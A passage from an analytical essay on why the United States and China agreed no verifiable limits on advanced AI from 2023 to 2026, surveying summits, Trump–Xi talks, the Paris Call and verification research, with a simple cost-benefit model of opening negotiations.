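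The promise was also weak. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) noted that it was not binding and that nothing guaranteed a formal agreement would follow. The promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the analysis that reaches the person deciding, so a president could make every launch decision personally and still depend on software for the warning that prompted it. In a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quoted the commander of American nuclear forces as saying that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission, where it helps to interpret large streams of data.

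## What stopped limits on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear launch in November 2024. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), the United States and China then held no official talks on AI for almost two years. This gap supports a simple explanation for the lack of a treaty: governments never bargained over one seriously enough for verification to become an obstacle. Detection rates and sealed rooms become important when two governments want a limit and need a way to trust it.

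### Willingness before monitoring

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that nuclear rivals must be open in principle to a deal before anyone can seriously consider enforcement. Weisiger thought that the great powers of 2024 were not, but agreed that experts are right to spend much of their time on how rivals can prove compliance without exposing themselves to spying.

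Weisiger gives two reasons why leaders did not pursue limits. First, they did not think that failing to agree would do them much harm. During the Cold War it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the danger of nuclear war feel real, and nothing comparable had happened since. Second, leaders worry about looking eager, because a rival who sees that they want an agreement can demand more in return, perhaps in a dispute unrelated to weapons. Two governments could therefore both want a limit without either saying so, even if neither expected the other to cheat.

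Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, applied similar reasoning to AI at the end of August. Lewis argued that an agreement requires a small number of parties that share a sense of the threat and agree that it needs a response. China and Russia seemed to Lewis unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and China seemed to believe it could manage the risks without pausing development. Lewis also thought that the United Nations had too many members to start such talks, and that company leaders should not take part as the equals of states.

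Lewis does not include verification among these conditions and raises it only for biological weapons, which are difficult to check for from a distance without the other side's consent. Lewis gives the example of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the United States bombed in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. Lewis also warns that China might negotiate to slow the United States down. In earlier talks on conventional weapons, China carefully proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute threshold could work the same way if only American companies were training models above it.

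The American and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November 2026 without any other party, which satisfied one of Lewis's conditions, a small number of parties. They still did not agree to any limit on the models themselves.

### Three summits, 2023 to 2025

The first global summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on research and to meet again. No state proposed a cap on training or capabilities, so nobody had to work out how to verify compliance.

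At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies, one of them Chinese, came closer to a limit. Each promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them. They also promised to be open about how they did this, unless that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

In a separate statement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. This was the closest any of the summits came to a joint limit set by states.

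The proposals did not appear in the final statement of the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The statement was not binding and contained nothing an inspector could have checked. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

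The United States helped draft declarations like the one from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but after a change of president it refused to sign the one from the Paris summit in February 2025. Methods for checking AI had not become worse in those nine months, so they don't explain the change.

States were willing to sign binding rules on AI during these years if the rules did not limit how powerful a system could be. In September 2024 the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign a Council of Europe convention that requires governments to ensure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets them exempt activities that protect national security. The parties report to a conference of members but do not have to admit inspectors.

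### September 2025 at the United Nations

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human approval. They thought a treaty should include verification that outsiders could audit and an independent body to oversee it. But the signatories were private individuals, and no government turned the call into a draft treaty. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such red lines.

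The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The system would use AI to inspect laboratories, not to check limits on AI itself. Trump did not explain in the speech what data it would use, who would run it or which laboratories would have to take part.

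The proposal is still evidence that the administration was willing to praise verification in public, even if it disliked other things about international agreements. The United States had rejected a verification protocol for the same convention in 2001, but in 2025 its president offered to lead an effort to verify compliance with it.

The United States also had a broader objection to AI agreements. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Even a perfect inspection device would not answer this objection, because an inspectorate that leaked nothing would still be an international body with authority over American AI.

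### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, and agreed with Xi to restart official talks on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting helped make the two countries' AI discussions more pragmatic. *Deep mutual distrust* reports that American officials hoped to hold at least one round of talks dedicated to AI before Xi came to Washington in September. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and authority to negotiate.

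That group would have been the natural place to discuss how to verify a limit on AI. After many delays, officials instead added AI to a meeting on trade and other issues between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng.

Pressure for a limit was growing outside government. Sam Altman proposed that Trump and Xi share the Nobel Peace Prize if they reached a deal on AI, and said it would not be hard because it was "like a one-page document". New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had a protocol of more than 150 pages, much of it on inspections and data exchange. A one-page agreement might state a shared goal but would leave nearly all the work of verification for later.

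Neither the American nor the Chinese government wanted an agreement to limit advanced AI. On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that calls for a slowdown were seen in China as an American attempt to stay ahead.

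In Washington ten days later, Xi was more open to managing AI than Trump was. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as somewhat open to setting boundaries, while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". According to the official Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said that people must keep AI under their control and that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. These are general principles, and it would be hard to say what would count as breaking them.

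The summit produced two agreements on AI: a dialogue about risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also describes an exchange of views, with the next round due in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026), found no major breakthroughs, though analysts welcomed the smaller steps.

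The channel requires a little trust, since a government could hide an incident. Another weakness, Weisiger points out, is that the more one side values a hotline, the more strongly the other can express displeasure by not answering it.

On 26 September, the day the agreements became public, Trump told reporters that people who wanted "brakes" were trying to stop American progress, and he compared fears about AI to the "hoax" of global warming. He said he would rather not combine efforts with China because the United States was leading by a lot. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

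Trump's remark about cooperation is the closest either president has come in public to objecting that inspection would expose too much. The leading country has more to lose when both sides open up. But Trump was rejecting cooperation in general, and nobody had asked him to admit Chinese inspectors. His remark about brakes was a separate objection. He did not want to slow down, and being able to confirm that China had slowed down too would not by itself have changed that.

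By November the plans for the dialogue were more detailed. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. Cooperation on testing could one day help verification, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on capabilities without tests that both sides accept. But sharing methods does not give either country the other's test results.

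Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November but left disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules there that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In China's account, both leaders called for cooperation, but no specific safety mechanism was described.

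The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person taking part. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions no way to check this. The promise is broader than the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, and just as hard to verify. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead.

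### The Paris Call

France sought commitments from a broader group, and on 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

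Outside testing is a kind of verification, so the Paris Call went further toward it than the earlier summits. But without a common limit, the testers would have no agreed standard to test against.

| Process | Binding limit proposed by a state | Verification | Main public objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | None | Research on testing | None to a limit |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | None, though 27 countries and the EU planned shared thresholds | Companies would report on themselves | China did not sign the states' text |
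| Paris summit, 2025 | None | None | Overregulation (US); vagueness and neglect of security (Britain) |
| Call for red lines, 2025 | None; private signatories asked for one | Part of the organisers' plan for a treaty | International control of AI (US) |
| Trump's bioweapons proposal, 2025 | None on AI | AI would do the checking | None on record from the US or China |
| Trump–Xi meetings, 2026 | None on AI models | Shared testing methods and an incident channel | Loss of the American lead (US); "fear-mongering" (China) |
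| Paris Call, 2026 | None | Outside testing "where appropriate" | US and China did not sign |

The column for binding limits is empty because every process in the table concerned advanced AI in general. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, several states proposed negotiating a binding text.

### Limits that need no inspection

If fear of cheating or of exposure through inspection were the main obstacle, governments should have found it easier to accept limits that anyone can check from outside. They could have started, for example, with a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain capability. Anyone can see a publication, so inspectors would not have to enter any building, although the parties would still need to agree on how to measure capability.

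Neither the United States nor China proposed such a rule in these talks. The United States also refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025, which was neither binding nor intrusive. After the September summit, it chose voluntary measures at home. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump announced an accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies.

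The refusals show that the Trump administration had reasons to say no that would have applied even with perfect verification. They are weaker evidence that concerns about verification played no part. A government may reject a vague statement because it expects the next one to be stricter. Rejecting a domestic limit is also consistent with worry about cheating, since a limit on American companies alone would leave Chinese companies unrestricted.

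The two governments made the Lima and Shenzhen promises without any verification, and each promise restricted something that neither government seemed eager to do. A cap on training runs would require them to give up far more.

China's position is less clear. It signed at Bletchley and in Paris but not in Seoul, where the states' text dealt with thresholds. In July 2026, according to EconoTimes, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said the same month that it was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI. It is easy to support rules in general, especially when the other side is certain to block them. Nobody has tested whether China would accept a cap on its own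 models.

The United States did impose one kind of limit on advanced AI, export controls on chips to China. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Export controls need enforcement but not China's consent. They also make a later agreement harder to verify. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply. A register of the world's chips would then depend on factories that only China can inspect.

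### Who paid for verification research

The obvious first step for a government that wanted a limit but doubted that anyone could check it would be to pay for better methods. From 1960, while the test-ban negotiators were stuck on the number of inspections, the United States paid for a large research programme on detecting explosions and set up about 120 standard seismograph stations in some 60 countries. The science improved during the talks as a result. The programme doesn't prove that the government wanted a ban, because it would have been useful for spying on Soviet tests even without a treaty.

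States have done little of this for AI. In September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice and asked governments and philanthropists to create funds for research on AI safety and verification. Two years later the field was still small, and no government had announced the serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind.

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues that Australia could be a credible contributor to verification because it has no leading AI companies to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. Australia already hosts 21 stations of the nuclear test-ban monitoring system. But its AI safety institute has only A$29.9 million over four years for all its work and no explicit mandate for verification, and the office that handles nuclear and chemical verification has no role in AI. The article urges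 the government to fund a joint research programme and to test monitoring equipment in working data centres, of which Australia has 160.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location checks on advanced chips, which verification would need, to keep the chips out of countries such as China. These checks could also help build the chip register that Scher and Thiergart recommend. However, the American government wanted them for watching other countries' chips, and a treaty would also let other countries watch American ones.

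Low spending has innocent explanations too. Officials may not have known that such research existed, or may have expected private donors to pay for it. Some relevant work is probably classified. Still, a few million dollars is very little for governments that call AI vital to their security, and leaders can usually find that much for a problem they want solved.

### No inspection plan to refuse

No state had formally proposed inspections to verify limits on advanced AI by December 2026, so none had rejected them. The closest thing to a refusal came in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip company, over possible "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China. American lawmakers had earlier called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

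The episode supports the worry that neither country would trust hardware made by the other. It is much weaker evidence about designs such as Cankaya's, which do not depend on that trust. China was objecting to an American device that would monitor Chinese users without giving China any information about American users.

Objections to the American proposals closest to a limit were also about something other than verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and would make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped to build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use the rules to protect themselves from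 competitors. Making every laboratory transparent would not answer that objection.

### Doubt that works before talks begin

However, doubts about verification may stop a deal before anyone proposes it, by persuading leaders that it is hopeless. A president who believes that the other side would cheat has no reason to send officials to discuss inspection procedures, so such doubts would leave no record of disputes over inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides foresee which deals would collapse and never make them.

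The Lowy Institute article calls the inability to be confident that others are complying "the major obstacle" to a pacing agreement, since each signatory would assume the others were cheating and do the same. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

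Some influential people have reasoned this way in public. In a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause AI if it needed to, because China might not pause too. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. Given the value of the technology and the "lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism", he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop.

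These doubts have some history. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise had no system of verification, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

However, both statements are mainly about whether China would agree to stop, and only partly about whether it would cheat after agreeing. Verification solves the problem of cheating. A government that expects China to refuse outright would still have a reason to skip the talks even if inspection improved.

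The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* fits better with the idea that early doubts discourage governments from negotiating. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They put building the tools ahead of a final agreement, which makes sense if governments are avoiding negotiations partly because the tools are missing.

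Amodei's change of position that autumn, however, suggests that doubt about enforcement did not keep him from calling for coordination. By September, he and Altman were both urging the United States to coordinate with China on slowing down, though the means of enforcing a deal had hardly improved since January. That doubt apparently did shape what he asked for. He still opposed a general pause, and the November plan began with American laws and fairly short delays.

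A simple model helps separate the explanations. Suppose a government values a working limit at G and the political capital it would use to open talks at C. There is a probability w that the other side is willing to make a deal, and a probability v that verification would work. Talks are worth opening if w × v × G is greater than C.

| Government | G | w | v | w × v × G | C | Opens talks? | Would research that raises v to 0.5 change this? |
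|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a limit, doubts verification | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | No | Yes, the value rises to 25 |
| Cares little about a limit | 15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 10 | No | No, the value rises to 3.75 |
| Expects the rival to refuse | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | No | No, the value rises to 5 |

None of the three governments holds talks or argues over inspectors, so their diplomatic records look the same. Only the first has much to gain from funding verification research, and it should be willing to spend up to 15 units if the research is certain to work. The lack of public funding for verification is therefore evidence against the idea that Washington and Beijing were eager for a limit and held back only by doubts about verifying it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that those doubts were one of several reasons leaders avoided talks.

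### How far to trust the stated reasons

Public statements are poor evidence of private motives. A government that wants to keep building can say that its rival would cheat, and a government that fears cheating can say that the danger is a hoax. "China would cheat" is an easy excuse for an American president, so the fact that Trump mostly gave other reasons is some evidence that cheating was not his main concern. But he also had reason not to accuse China of bad faith, since that would have hurt his relationship with Xi and the trade agreements he wanted. He courted Xi throughout 2026, and told him in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem while they were both in charge. Chinese officials had similar reasons for tact.

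The explanation that best fits both governments' behaviour is that each cared about who would be ahead. A freeze at the present level would keep the United States in the lead, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade to bring China to a mutual agreement. A cap high enough for China to catch up would end the US lead, which Trump has said he will keep. Inspectors could confirm that both sides were complying with either rule, but they could not make it attractive to the side it disadvantaged.

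Verification might still matter to this bargain, because the United States would be more likely to trade away part of its lead if it knew that China could not then overtake it in secret. Trump's refusal to slow down could partly reflect the lack of that assurance, though he never said so. The diplomatic record does not show how much this concern influenced him, because nobody made an offer good enough to reveal it.

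The test-ban talks suggest that the silence about verification is not necessarily good news, because the superpowers were arguing over how many inspections to allow soon after they began bargaining. If Washington and Beijing ever set up the working group that American officials wanted in 2026, and give it a limit to negotiate, its members will face the problems of detection and secrecy almost at once.
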